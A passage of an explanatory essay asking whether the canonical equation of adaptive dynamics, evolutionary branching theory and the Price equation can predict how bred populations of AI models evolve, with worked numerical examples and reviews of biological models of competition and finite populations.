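# Can the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics predict how populations of AI models evolve?

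## The canonical equation and what it assumes

Adaptive dynamics is a branch of evolutionary theory that studies how traits evolve through long series of inherited changes. Its main tool, the canonical equation, is a differential equation for how fast and in which direction a trait evolves. Biologists developed it in the 1990s for organisms that compete for food or space. Engineers now breed populations of AI models too, by copying a model, altering the copies, scoring them and copying the best ones again. No published study seems to have fitted the equation to a measured population of AI models, so judging whether it can predict how they evolve requires comparing the theory's assumptions with how engineers breed models.

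Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and ordinary training does not change, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

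A copy can inherit any of this. Evolution strategies add a little random noise to the weights of a parent network and favour the noise that helped. Population-based training replaces members that do badly with copies of members that do well, including both weights and hyperparameters, then slightly changes the hyperparameters. In self-play leagues, agents score by beating each other. Other systems pass on source code. They use a language model to rewrite a program, keep the rewrites that score well and repeat the process. Selection usually depends on a number, such as a benchmark score, win rate or download count.

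### Residents, mutants and invasion fitness

A trait is any measurable property that a variant passes on to its copies, such as a hyperparameter, a single weight, or a behavioural tendency like how often a model refuses a request. At any given moment, the whole population is of one type, called the resident. A mutant is a new variant that starts as a single copy. The step is the difference in trait between the mutant and its parent.

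Nearly everything in the theory turns on one function. The invasion fitness f(y, x) is the growth rate of a rare mutant with trait y in a population of residents with trait x. Baar, Bovier and Champagnat (2015), in *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics*, work with individuals that give birth at rate b(y), die at rate d(y), and also die from competition, which gives

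f(y, x) = b(y) − d(y) − c(y, x) · n(x)

Here c(y, x) is the pressure that one resident puts on the mutant, and n(x) is the population size at which the residents settle. When y equals x, births and deaths balance, so f(x, x) is zero however good the trait is. Metz (2012), in *Adaptive dynamics*, describes evolution as a climb on a landscape that sinks under the climber, so that residents always stay at sea level. This selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that the same mutant may thrive among one type of resident and fail among another.

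AI breeding often has a simpler structure. If a breeder scores every variant on the same fixed test, and a mutant's growth rate is the difference between its score and the resident's, then f(y, x) = S(y) − S(x), and the fitness landscape has the same shape whichever variant is resident. Metz calls a function that evolution maximises an optimisation principle, and regards such functions as exceptions in ecology. They may well be the norm among AI populations, with leagues and markets as the exceptions.

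The selection gradient g(x) is the slope of f(y, x) with respect to the mutant's trait y, evaluated at y = x. Where it is positive, mutants with trait values slightly above the resident's can increase in number, and those with values slightly below cannot. A trait value where the gradient is zero is called a singular point. Evolution may stop there, or the population may split in two under conditions that require a separate model.

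### From single mutants to a differential equation

Theorists had used equations of the canonical form for years, justifying them by analogy with hill climbing or by other plausibility arguments. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The dynamical theory of coevolution*, derived one from the births and deaths of individuals. They assumed a large population with a single resident trait, in which mutants are so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next has any effect.

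If n residents each give birth at rate b, and a fraction μ of births produce mutants, then mutants appear at rate μ · b · n. The distribution M(z) gives the share of mutants with step z.

Most of these mutants vanish, including most of the advantageous ones, because a lone copy can easily die before it reproduces. For a mutant with birth rate b and death rate d, the chance that its line escapes extinction is 1 − d/b if b is greater than d, and zero otherwise. The invasion fitness f is b − d, so when f is positive the chance of escape is f/b. In this approximation, the line of a mutant with even a slight disadvantage always dies out.

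When mutational steps are small, the fitness of a mutant at x + z is roughly the slope times the step, g(x) · z, because f(x, x) is zero. Its chance of escape is then g(x) · z / b. Multiplying the supply of mutants by this chance gives the rate of successful mutants with step z, which is μ · n · M(z) · g(x) · z. The birth rate b cancels because faster reproduction produces more mutants but gives each one a lower chance of escape for the same fitness advantage.

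A successful mutant replaces the resident and moves the trait by z. So the expected speed of the trait is the last expression times z once more, added up over all steps in the favoured direction. That sum contains z², and if steps up and down are equally likely it comes to half of the step variance σ². The result is the canonical equation for one trait:

dx/dt = ½ · μ · σ² · n(x) · g(x)

Step size matters so much because it is squared in the equation. A mutant with twice the step moves the trait twice as far and is also twice as likely to survive.

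As an invented example, suppose a population has 10,000 residents with a birth rate of 1, so that a unit of time is about one lifetime. The gradient is 0.2, each mutation moves the trait up or down by 0.05, and one birth in ten million produces a mutant. A mutant then appears once every 1,000 lifetimes. Half of the mutants change the trait in the favored direction. These have an advantage of 0.01, and one in a hundred of them survives. A takeover therefore begins once every 200,000 lifetimes and moves the trait by 0.05. That is a speed of 0.00000025 per lifetime, the same as the equation gives. At this speed, the trait takes four million lifetimes to move by 1.

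Nobody breeds AI models for four million generations, but breeders can speed up evolution by choosing a much higher mutation rate and a larger step size. However, the derivation of the canonical equation assumes that both are small.

The factor of one half in the canonical equation depends on the variance in the number of offspring per lifetime. *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics for Mendelian diploids and haplo-diploids* (Metz and de Kovel, 2013) covers organisms with arbitrary life histories, and in its version of the equation a good mutant is less likely to survive when that variance is higher. In the simple birth-and-death model the variance is 2, which gives the one half. A breeding program that distributed copies more evenly would let more good mutants survive.

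Some AI breeders go further and always keep the better scorer, so an improved mutant is certain to survive, however small its advantage. Redoing the derivation with this rule gives a speed of evolution that depends on the average size of favourable steps and the sign of the gradient, but not on its steepness. (This is a variation on Dieckmann and Law's argument, not a published result.) Whether the canonical form applies therefore depends on how the breeder turns scores into copies, even when mutations are rare and small.

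### Several traits, and mutation with a bias

With several traits, x becomes a list of trait values and the selection gradient a list of slopes, one for each trait. Dieckmann and Law's equation keeps its form, except that a matrix C takes the place of the variance:

dx/dt = ½ · μ · n(x) · C · g(x)

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the mutation steps in each trait. The other entries are the covariances, which are large when the same mutation tends to alter two traits together. These covariances turn the population's path away from the direction in which fitness increases fastest.

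Suppose that selection favours correct answers with a slope of 1 and disfavours long answers with a slope of −0.5, and that steps in the two traits have variance 1 each and covariance 0.9, because changes that make answers more correct mostly make them longer. Correctness then changes in proportion to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and length in proportion to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Answers get longer although selection works against length. An observer who saw only the trend in length would wrongly conclude that the breeder rewards long answers.

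Traits can also stop changing while selection still favours change. This happens when no mutation produces the combination of changes that the gradient favours, so the product of C and g is zero. According to Metz, C is often the main influence on how long evolution takes and which of several end points a population reaches. With several traits, it can determine whether a singular point attracts at all. He complains that biologists have had little to say about what these matrices look like.

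C is easier to measure in AI populations than in biological ones, because a developer can perturb a thousand copies of a network, measure the behaviour of each, and compute the covariances directly. Metz and de Kovel calculate C from the covariance of genetic changes and the slope of the map from genes to traits. The same formula should hold with weights in place of genes, as long as the behaviour responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. They warn that the slope changes as evolution proceeds, so C need not stay constant, and this applies to AI populations too. A matrix measured at the start of a run may be inaccurate by the end, though treating it as constant is safe near a singular point, where the traits hardly move.

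All this took steps in opposite directions to be equally likely. *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics*, a study that made the equation rigorous for symmetric steps, also extended it to biased ones. Baar and colleagues state the one-trait version as a sum over favourable steps only. In the notation used above, the speed is

dx/dt = μ · n(x) · g(x) · (sum of z² · M(z) over steps z with the same sign as g)

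In the canonical equation for a single trait, bias in mutation changes the speed of evolution but not its direction, provided that some mutants still go the favoured way. If nine mutants in ten go down and one goes up, with steps of equal size, a trait under upward selection still rises because the downward mutants die out, but at a fifth of the speed it would have with unbiased mutation. This holds only because mutation is rare. When every copy changes a little in the same direction, there are no unchanged residents left to outcompete the changed ones.

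### Rare mutations in a large population

This assumption is called separation of time scales. Bovier and Kraut (2026) explain in *Stochastic individual-based models* that it means the population settles into its ecological equilibrium before a new mutation arises, which amounts to a low rate of advantageous mutations in the trait. Metz, who helped found the field, concedes that in reality the assumption "holds good only rather rarely", but argues that results based on it are often fair approximations if one looks coarsely enough.

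The early proofs don't establish how population size, mutation probability and step size must compare in an actual population, because they first let mutations become infinitely rare in an infinite population and only afterwards let the steps shrink to zero. Baar and colleagues took all the limits at once and derived explicit conditions. Leaving out some small exponents that give the proof room, σ must be well above 1/√K and u must be well below σ/(K ln K), where K is the scale of the population, u is the mutation probability and σ is the size of the steps.

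The condition on σ is needed because a resident population of scale K fluctuates by roughly 1/√K of its size, and if steps are smaller than that, the fluctuations can reverse the sign of a mutant's advantage. The equation alone does not show that steps can be too small. The condition on u prevents a second successful mutant from starting to spread while the first is still replacing the residents. It tightens as steps shrink, because a mutant with a slighter advantage takes longer to replace them. Baar and colleagues also require that mutations not be extremely rare, because the resident population would otherwise move away from its equilibrium between mutations.

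The invented population of 10,000 meets the theorem's conditions. Its steps of 0.05 are larger than 1/√K = 0.01, and its mutation probability of one in ten million is below σ/(K ln K), which is about five in ten million. A takeover in this population lasts about 1,800 lifetimes, during which one or two further mutants appear and almost surely fail. The proof allows these failed mutants, whereas earlier proofs required that no mutations occur during a takeover. In a population of 100, which is closer to the size of an AI breeding experiment, steps must be well above 0.1 and well below 1, which leaves hardly any room. With steps of 0.3, fewer than one copy in 1,500 may be a mutant. These figures are rough because the theorem concerns a limit and gives no constants, but a breeder who alters every copy mutates them far too often to meet the condition.

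Metz and de Kovel think that the separation of timescales need not be strict when mutational steps are small. Mutants that spread at the same time do change each other's environment, but the effect on invasion fitness is of a higher order in the step size than the terms the equation keeps. Clonal interference is still a problem. In a population that reproduces by copying, a better mutant may displace a promising one partway through its rise, and the displaced mutant's contribution is lost. Metz and de Kovel therefore expect real clonal populations to evolve more slowly than the equation implies. Sexual populations largely avoid this because recombination can combine two good mutations in one descendant. Copied AI models are clonal unless the breeder deliberately merges them, so the equation probably overestimates how fast they evolve.

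Paul (2024), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models*, looked at mutations that are much more frequent. There the mutation probability is K to the power −α, with α between 0 and 1. At K = 10,000 and α = ½ that means one birth in a hundred. Mutants one step away from the resident are then always around, and evolution no longer has to wait for a lucky one. The speed depends on how long a mutant already present takes to grow to dominance, and that time is inversely proportional to its invasion fitness. For one trait Paul arrives at

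dx/dt = g(x)

on a suitably stretched time scale. The direction agrees with the older equation. The step variance has disappeared, because chance no longer picks which mutant comes next, although the size of a step still enters through the time scale.

With two traits, the agreement is looser. Paul allows mutations in only one trait at a time, and the population at first moves only along the trait with the steeper slope. If it reaches a curve where both slopes are equal, it may then follow that curve in small alternating steps. On a diagonal curve, Paul's formula gives half the speed expected from the length of the gradient. So when mutation is frequent, the set of possible mutations can determine the population's route even without covariance.

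Paul's result does not fully cover frequent mutation, however. The traits lie on a grid, the proof takes α to 1 before it shrinks the steps, and it excludes certain sequences of takeovers. One of Paul's examples falls outside these conditions. It has three traits, 0, 1 and 2, with birth rates that rise steeply from 0 to 2 and α = ¾. Trait 2, a mutant of a mutant, can then become dominant before trait 1, which never becomes resident.

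Assuming an infinite population also obscures the difference between the average path and a single run. Dieckmann and Law's equation approximates the mean path over many runs. In their simulations of a predator and its prey, ten runs from the same starting point, near the boundary between two basins of attraction, split into two bundles that ended in different places, so no single curve describes both. People who evolve large AI models can seldom afford ten runs. For finite populations, *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics* replaces the equation with a random process that includes drift, the change in a population through chance alone.

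### Small steps, and the test that does not need them

A step counts as small if it is much shorter than the distance over which fitness changes shape. A step that is small on a long, even slope may therefore be too large on a rugged one. Dieckmann and Law make this precise by keeping higher-order terms in the expansion of fitness around the resident. Their first-order equation becomes exact as the step variance goes to zero, or as fitness (relative to the birth rate) becomes linear in the trait. Away from these limits, two kinds of error appear.

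One is displacement, meaning that with finite steps the trait may not come to rest where the gradient is zero. The shift is second-order if mutation is asymmetric and third-order if it is symmetric, so it is usually small. In special cases, though, a point that is an equilibrium under the equation is not one when steps are finite.

The other error is in the speed near a peak. The first-order equation makes it proportional to the remaining distance, so the trait approaches the peak exponentially. But as the resident nears the peak, most mutants overshoot. Only those that land between the resident and the equally good point on the far side have any advantage, and that window narrows as the resident gets closer. The speed is then proportional to the fourth power of the distance, so halving the distance makes progress sixteen times slower. The remaining distance shrinks as time to the power −1/3.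 Dieckmann and Law checked this against 20 simulated histories of their predator and found an exponent of −0.3154. An AI population that improves quickly and then slows sharply may be showing this effect, even if nothing is wrong with the test or the population.

The differential equation fails for larger steps, but the invasion test that underlies it still works. The test uses only the sign of f(y, x), and y need not be close to x. *Adaptive dynamics of alternating Prisoner's Dilemma with memory N* (2026), a study of strategies in a repeated game, makes the same distinction. Comparing vastly different types makes sense for an invader from another ecosystem, while the differential equation applies to gradual evolution within one species.

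In the same paper, a mutant that passes the test goes on to become the majority. This does not always hold for large steps, because a mutant whose advantage depends on being rare may grow at first and then stall. Baar and colleagues add a reverse test, which requires that the old resident cannot grow when it is rare among the mutants, so that f(x, y) is negative. If both types can grow when rare, they coexist. Away from singular points, the reverse test is unnecessary if steps are small. Dieckmann and Law report a theorem that, in the standard Lotka–Volterra equations for competing populations, a mutant sufficiently close to the resident either takes over or dies out whenever the gradient is not zero.

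For one trait, Metz recommends a pairwise invasibility plot, which shows the sign of f for every pair of resident and mutant. The plot shows which jumps are possible from each resident trait value, including jumps across valleys that no series of small steps could cross.

If mutations are rare, the two tests are enough to make a forecast without a differential equation. Baar and colleagues describe a theorem by Champagnat for mutational steps of fixed size. In a large population with rare mutation, the resident trait jumps at random from one value to the next, and the rate of each jump is the rate at which that mutant appears times its chance of survival. A breeder with 50 candidate variants could in principle measure f for all 2,450 ordered pairs and simulate the jumps. If success depends only on the score on one fixed test, 50 scores are enough. When steps are small, a single slope at each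 trait value can replace the table of pairwise measurements, but the breeder can still use the table where the slope is meaningless.

### Imperfect inheritance and the Price equation

The canonical equation also assumes that copies resemble their parents. *The mathematics of Darwinian evolution* (Ferriere, Méléard and colleagues, 2003) reviews models in which an offspring has exactly its parent's trait unless a mutation occurs at birth. It leaves other kinds of transmission, including cultural inheritance, to later theory.

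Many AI models don't fit this assumption, even though computers copy files perfectly, because they keep training after they are copied and their own copies inherit the resulting changes. The canonical equation has no term for this kind of inheritance. Bovier and Kraut recall that Lamarck believed animals also adapted during life and passed the changes on. Biologists moved away from that idea, but passing on changes from training is ordinary practice in machine learning.

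The Price equation does. It splits the change in the mean of a trait, from one generation to the next, into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a few lines. Let each variant have a trait x and a relative growth w, which is its number of copies divided by the average number. Let Δx be the difference between the trait of its copies and its own. Then

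change in mean trait = Cov(w, x) + E(w · Δx)

The covariance is positive when variants with higher trait values leave more copies. The second term is the average change between parent and copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. Frank insists that the equation is only notation, a rearrangement of the definition of "change in the mean". It therefore holds for steps of any size and for any mutation rate.

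In an invented example of the Price equation, three models have trait values 1, 2 and 3 and leave 0, 1 and 2 copies respectively. Further training then lowers each copy's trait value by 0.5. The covariance between trait value and number of copies is 2/3 and the transmission term is −1/2, so the mean trait value should rise by 1/6. The copies have trait values 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the mean does rise by that amount, from 2 to about 2.17.

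Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of a regression of growth on the trait. With several traits, this becomes a covariance matrix times a list of slopes. When the population is tightly clustered around its mean, the slopes become gradients, and the selection term closely resembles the canonical equation. But the matrix in the Price equation describes standing variance, the spread among variants that coexist at one moment, while the matrix in the canonical equation describes the steps of new mutants, most of which will never become common.

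Frank also fits many learning algorithms into the same form. One is gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, in which each update moves the weights along the slope of performance. But a single network in training is not a population, and the shared form is not enough to make theorems about mutants and residents apply to it.

The Price equation cannot forecast by itself either. In the example of the three models, the variance of the trait falls from 2/3 among the models to 2/9 among their copies. If growth depends on the trait with the same slope in the next generation, and training again lowers each copy by 0.5, the selection term is 2/9 and the mean falls by about 0.28. The mean rose in the previous generation, and the trend reverses because selection reduced the variation and nothing replaced it. A forecast needs an account of where new variation comes from and of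 how growth depends on the variants present. The canonical equation provides both for rare mutants that differ little from their parents.

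## How a population splits in a model of resource competition

The canonical equation follows one resident trait, so it cannot describe a population splitting in two, but it helps locate where a split could begin. When mutational steps are small and the selection gradient is not zero, a successful mutant replaces the resident. With a single trait, two types can therefore start to coexist only near a singular point, where the gradient is zero. Whether the population splits there depends on the curvature of invasion fitness, which the canonical equation leaves out.

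### The conditions for a split

Geritz, Metz and colleagues (1996), in *The Dynamics of Adaptation and Evolutionary Branching*, classified singular points by second derivatives. Let f_yy be the curvature of f(y, x) in the mutant's trait, f_xx its curvature in the resident's trait, and f_xy the mixed derivative, all at the singular point. A branching point meets these conditions:

- g = 0, as at every singular point.
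- f_xy + f_yy < 0. This sum is the rate at which the gradient changes along the trait. If it is negative, the gradient is positive below the point and negative above it, so small steps lead towards the point from both sides. This is convergence stability.
- f_yy > 0. A resident at the point then sits at a minimum of fitness, and nearby mutants on both sides can invade.

Two types can last together only if each can grow when it is rare among the other. With one trait, the conditions above imply that two types close to the point, one on either side, can do this. Because f(x, x) is zero for every x, the second derivatives satisfy f_xx + 2f_xy + f_yy = 0. Substituting for f_xy in the condition for convergence stability gives f_xx > f_yy, so if f_yy is positive, f_xx is positive too. If the two types are each a small distance h from the point, each has an invasion fitness of about h² · (f_xx +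 f_yy) among the other. This is positive, so both can invade.

Coexistence alone does not make a split, because the two types might drift back together. Champagnat and Méléard (2011), in *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching*, give the fitness of a third type z that appears among two residents x₁ and x₂ near the singular point. It is roughly

½ · f_yy · (z − x₁) · (z − x₂)

If f_yy is positive, a mutant's invasion fitness is positive outside the interval between the residents and negative inside it, so only mutants more extreme than the residents can invade. Each successful mutant leaves a former resident in the middle, where it dies out, and the gap widens. If f_yy is negative, only mutants between the residents can invade, and the gap closes.

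### Why a fixed landscape cannot split a population

Selection can bring a population to a fitness minimum, even though it favours fitter mutants at every step, because each replacement changes the fitness landscape. On its way to a branching point, the population climbs away from a minimum behind it, but the minimum moves faster and catches up.

On a fixed landscape, the fitness minimum does not move as the population evolves. If a breeder scores every variant on the same test, so that f(y, x) = S(y) − S(x), then f_yy is the curvature of S and f_xy is zero. Convergence stability requires this curvature to be negative and branching requires it to be positive, so no point can satisfy both. Moreover, f(x, y) is always −f(y, x), so if one type can invade another, the reverse is impossible. This holds for steps of any size and for any number of traits. Even a landscape with several peaks will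 almost never maintain several types. Geritz and colleagues point out that the peaks will almost never be exactly equal in height, and the type on the highest one eventually displaces the rest.

They also give a more general limit. The number of types that can coexist is at most the number of independent ways in which the population alters its environment. On a fixed test, the residents affect a mutant's prospects only through one quantity, the score it has to beat, so only one type can persist. A breeder who uses such a test may see two types together for a while, but selection will not maintain both. If the breeder deducts points for similarity to other variants, fitness depends on which others are present, and a lasting split becomes possible.

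### A model with one resource axis

*Evolutionary branching in a stochastic population model with discrete mutational steps* (Sagitov, Mehlig and colleagues, 2012) studies a very simple model of a population that can split. Individuals compete for resources, and each individual's trait x determines its niche. A niche can support N · e^(−x²) individuals, so this carrying capacity is largest at x = 0. Individuals with traits x and y compete with strength e^(−(1+α)(x−y)²), which falls faster with the difference between their traits when α is larger. Each individual lives for one generation and leaves either two offspring or none. With a small probability μ, an offspring's trait differs from its parent's by one step of size ε, which is equally likely to be up or down.

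A rare mutant y among residents x leaves on average

2 / (1 + e^(−(y−x)(αy−(2+α)x)))

offspring, and its invasion fitness is the logarithm of this number. Differentiating at y = x gives a selection gradient of −x, so the trait evolves towards 0 from either side. Among residents at 0, the fitness of a mutant is approximately αy²/2, and its curvature is α. The standard theory therefore predicts a split at 0 for any positive α, however small.

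Selection favours leaving the best niche because competition is stronger there. With α = 9, a mutant at 0.1 has about 1% less carrying capacity than the residents at 0, but the residents compete 9.5% less strongly with it than with each other. It also follows from the formula that when the residents are at x, the fitness minimum is at x(1 + 1/α). With α = 9, the minimum is at 1.0 when the residents are at 0.9, and at 0.10 when they are at 0.09. The gap shrinks as the residents approach 0, where they and the minimum coincide.

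The canonical equation for this model is

dx/dt = −μ · ε² · N · e^(−x²) · x

This equation lacks the usual factor of one half because the number of offspring has a variance of 1 here, rather than 2 as in the birth-and-death model. More importantly, it does not contain α, so someone who fit it perfectly to the population's path toward 0 still could not tell from the fit whether the population would split once it got there.

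The same is true of many other models. Ispolatov, Madhok and Doebeli (2015), in *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, point out that the canonical equation depends only on the first derivatives of competition and carrying capacity, so infinitely many models share the same equation. For any canonical equation from a broad class, they construct a "minimal" model in which the population never splits. They then add a bell-shaped competition term. Its slope is zero where mutant and resident are equal, so the equation doesn't change, but the population splits if the term is strong enough. To predict a split in an AI population, a developer would therefore have to measure the curvature of invasion fitness as well as its slope, by testing rare variants on both sides of the resident.

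### What finite steps change

For infinitely small steps, the theory predicts that the population in this model splits at 0, the two branches move apart symmetrically, and both split again at the same time, at about ±0.27 when α = 9.

Sagitov and colleagues simulated the model with α = 9, steps of 0.01 and a population-size parameter N of 5 million. The population first split at a trait value of x = 0.05. The branches then moved apart unevenly, and the next two splits came at different times. In ten other runs, with N at 1 million and x starting at 2, the canonical equation matched the average path well until x approached 0. All ten populations split at positive values of x.

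The invasion test determines where the population splits. For a resident at x > 0 and a mutant one step of size ε closer to 0, the mutant's advantage is about xε + αε²/2. Once the mutant has taken over, the advantage of the old resident, now rare, is about −(x − ε)ε + αε²/2. Suppose α = 9, the resident is at 0.06 and the mutant is at 0.05. The mutant has an advantage of 0.00105 and the old resident a disadvantage of 0.00005, so the old type disappears. One step later, with traits of 0.05 and 0.04, the mutant's advantage is 0.00095, and the old resident now has an advantage of 0.00005. Both can grow when rare, so both stay. In general, two neighbouring types can coexist once x is below (1 + α/2)ε, which is 0.055 in this example. Because the population moves in whole steps, it first meets this condition at 0.05.

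The zone shrinks in proportion to the step, so in the limit of small steps the split happens at exactly 0. In 300 further runs starting from 0.07, in populations of three sizes, nearly all the splits that occurred fell inside the zone. A few came one step early. Sagitov and colleagues attribute these to slow takeovers, in which the old type is still present when the next mutant appears.

The canonical equation fails here because it includes only the slope and omits the curvature. At x = 0.05, the slope contributes 0.0005 of the mutant's advantage of 0.00095 and the curvature contributes 0.00045, so the equation misses almost half of the advantage. Near an ordinary fitness peak, where the curvature is negative, the equation overestimates the advantage.

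Finite steps also make the branches unequal from the start. By the model's equilibrium formula, the type at 0.04 settles at about 95% of the population and the type at 0.05 at 5%. Chance can easily eliminate the smaller group before the split begins. If both survive, the next new type is almost certain to descend from the larger group and appear at 0.03. After that, the branches advance one step at a time in random order. The asymmetry partly corrects itself, because the branch closer to 0 has a larger population and its mutants are more likely to survive. Sagitov and colleagues estimate that the pair deviates from symmetry by an amount on the order of √ε, or 0.1 for these steps. This deviation is large compared with 0.27, and enough for one branch to split again well before the other.

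A different model of competition shows the same inequality. *Adaptation in a stochastic multi-resources chemostat model* (Champagnat, Jabin and Méléard, 2014) simulates bacteria in a vessel with a steady inflow of two nutrients. A higher trait value x makes the bacteria better at using one nutrient and worse at using the other, and the trait adds ax² to their death rate. Putting these parameters into the definition of invasion fitness gives (½ − a)y² for a rare mutant with trait y among residents with trait 0, so the population should split only if a is below ½. In the simulations, it split in both runs with a = ¼, but not in the run with a = ½ or the run with a = 1. One split began at 0 with branches of similar size, and the other began away from 0 with branches that at first differed greatly in size.

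### A proof of the criterion

The branching conditions were first justified by a plausible argument about rare mutants. Champagnat and Méléard later proved them for a single trait in populations whose members compete directly. They take the limits in the same order as the early proofs of the canonical equation, with the limit of small mutation steps last. Suppose the canonical equation leads to a singular point where f_xx > f_yy and f_xx + f_yy is not zero. If the steps are small enough, the population splits with probability 1 when f_yy is positive and probability 0 when it is negative.

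A population counts as having split only if two types emerge from one and the distance between them keeps growing. Coexistence is a weaker condition. In one example, the birth rate follows a bell curve of width σ_b around 0, and competition between two types follows a bell curve of width σ_c in the distance between them. Pairs of types near 0 can coexist whatever the widths are, but the population splits only if σ_c is smaller than σ_b, meaning that competition falls off over a shorter distance than the birth rate does. Otherwise, coexisting types converge again. So finding two coexisting variants in a population of AI models would not establish that the population had split. An observer would also need to check whether later variants were moving further apart.

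The proof does not give a time for the split. It shows only that the split takes longer than any period over which the canonical equation describes the population, because a solution of the equation never quite reaches a singular point.

### The shape of the population

All these arguments treat each type as a single point. Real populations contain a spread of traits, and with more than one trait the shape of that spread can determine how the population splits. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, using a game in which individuals invest in a good that they share with a partner. Each individual played two such games at once, and its two traits were its investments in each. The games were identical, so mutants equally far from the branching point had the same fitness, whatever their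 direction. The standard theory therefore does not predict a split in any particular direction.

In simulations of 10,000 individuals, however, populations tended to split at right angles to the path they had arrived by. Henriques and colleagues ran 600 simulations for each of five directions of approach. The tendency disappeared when they used a method that reduces each strain to a single point, but returned when they calculated the evolution of the whole distribution without randomness.

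Henriques and colleagues argue that selection keeps removing individuals that lag behind in the direction the population is evolving, while individuals that differ only at right angles to that direction are equally fit and can spread out. The population therefore reaches the branching point as a cloud stretched at right angles to its path. The branching point is a fitness minimum, so the individuals furthest from the centre do best, and most of these are at the two ends of the cloud. To test whether the cloud's shape determined the direction of the split, they started populations at the branching point with the two traits correlated either positively or negatively. The populations most often split along the direction of the correlation.

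The direction of the split can have lasting effects. If investments in both goods rise together during the approach, a split at right angles to that path produces two strains, each specialising in one good. After a different approach, the population may divide into one strain that contributes to both goods and one that contributes to neither. When one game counts for more than the other, the population tends to split along the more important trait, but the approach still has some influence.

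### Many traits

With several traits, f_yy becomes a matrix of second derivatives, and the population may split along any direction in which the curvature is positive. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004) caution in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation* that mutual invasibility no longer follows from the other conditions and must be checked separately.

A population with more traits has more directions in which it could split. As an invented example, suppose that the curvature is −1 in each trait alone, so that no single trait could split the population, and that the mixed derivative for every pair of traits is 0.3. With d traits, the curvature is −1 + 0.3(d − 1) along the direction in which all the traits change by the same amount. This is −0.7 for two traits and +0.2 for five, and the positive value is enough for a split.

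Doebeli and Ispolatov (2010), in *Complexity and Diversity*, found the same tendency in models of organisms whose ecology depends on many interacting traits. With few traits, frequency dependence had to be strong to generate diversity, but with many traits the conditions for diversity were easy to satisfy. This result depends on the interactions staying equally strong as traits are added. *Organismal complexity and the potential for evolutionary diversification* derives a positive relation between the number of traits and diversity from a similar argument about curvature, and it too assumes that the potential for two traits to interact does not depend on how many others there are. Whether these results apply to AI models is an open question. A network may have billions of weights, but far fewer independent behaviours may affect its success against other variants.

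More traits also make it less likely that the population reaches a singular point. In the competition models that Ispolatov and colleagues discuss, almost all evolutionary paths become chaotic when the number of traits is large enough. The population can still split without reaching a singular point. The gradient pushes it in one direction, and at right angles to the gradient the slope is zero, as it is at a singular point. If the curvature in one of these perpendicular directions is positive and large enough to outweigh the directional selection, the population splits while it continues to move. But the gradient keeps turning, so a direction may allow a split only briefly. In simulations of individuals by Ispolatov and colleagues, populations split in this way when competition was strong enough.

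After a population splits, its evolution may become harder to predict and then easier again as it diversifies. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017) reports that, in models with few traits, communities with few types usually settle down, those with intermediate diversity often keep changing in complicated ways, and very diverse ones also settle down.

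### Objections to the theory

Critics have questioned how much of this applies to real organisms. In 2005 the theorists Waxman and Gavrilets published two articles on adaptive dynamics. The title of one lists its subjects as terminology, gradient dynamics and "the ease of sympatric speciation", meaning how easily a species splits without geographical separation.

The difficulty with speciation arises only in sexual populations. If members of two branches mate, their offspring tend to fall between the branches, where fitness is lowest, and interbreeding keeps filling the gap. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues accept that models of clones cannot explain how interbreeding stops, and that branching is not the same as speciation. They defend only the claim that branching identifies ecological conditions in which selection favours extremes and different types can persist together. Geritz and Metz's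 1996 paper had already suggested that interbreeding could stop because intermediate offspring do badly, so selection favours individuals that mate within their own branch. Copied AI models do not interbreed, although a developer who merged the weights of models from two branches might recreate the problem.

The assumption of rare mutations is questionable for clones too. In 1996 Geritz and colleagues called rare mutations of small effect "a very realistic assumption for almost all evolutionary situations", but Metz, a co-author, later conceded that the separation of time scales seldom holds. They defended the assumption on the grounds that branching in numerical experiments was not very sensitive to this separation. The 2004 paper adds that quantitative genetics, which studies selection on variation already present in a population, leads to an equation of the same form, with the standing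 variance replacing the supply of mutations. So the trait should move in the same direction even when mutations are common. This reply is convincing for a single trait. With several traits, correlations in the standing variance can change the direction in which the population evolves, and the experiments of Henriques and colleagues show that they can also determine which two types emerge from a split.

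## How population size and chance delay a split

The branching conditions describe a population so large that chance matters only while a mutant is rare. In a smaller population, chance affects the residents too. Some leave more copies than expected from their fitness and others leave none, so the mix of variants changes even when all are equally fit. Biologists call this genetic drift. On average it removes variation, and a population needs variation on both sides of a branching point to split.

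### One game at three population sizes

Wakano and Iwasa (2013), in *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, studied the effect in a public-goods game that Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback had introduced in 2004. A player's trait is the amount, between 0 and 1, that it invests in a good it shares with a partner. Both players benefit from the total, but each pays for its own investment. With Wakano and Iwasa's parameter values, a player who invests y alongside a partner who invests x receives

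P(y, x) = 1 + 6(x + y) − 1.4(x + y)² − 4.56y + 1.6y²

The terms in x + y are the benefit, which rises more slowly as the total grows. The last two terms are the cost, which also rises more slowly as investment grows.

When everyone invests x, the slope of the payoff in a player's own investment is 1.44 − 2.4x. This is positive below 0.6 and negative above it, so small steps move the population toward 0.6 from either side. The curvature there is 0.4, because the cost flattens out faster than the benefit. Players who invest slightly more or slightly less than 0.6 therefore do better than the residents, which makes 0.6 a branching point. A large population should split into contributors and free-riders, and the game's inventors saw this happen in a simulation of 10,000 players.

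Selection acts on payoffs relative to the population's average, which is about 4 at the branching point. The curvature of relative fitness, w₂, which serves as f_yy in the branching conditions, is therefore about 0.1. Selection is so weak that a mutant 0.02 away from the residents has an advantage of only two in 100,000.

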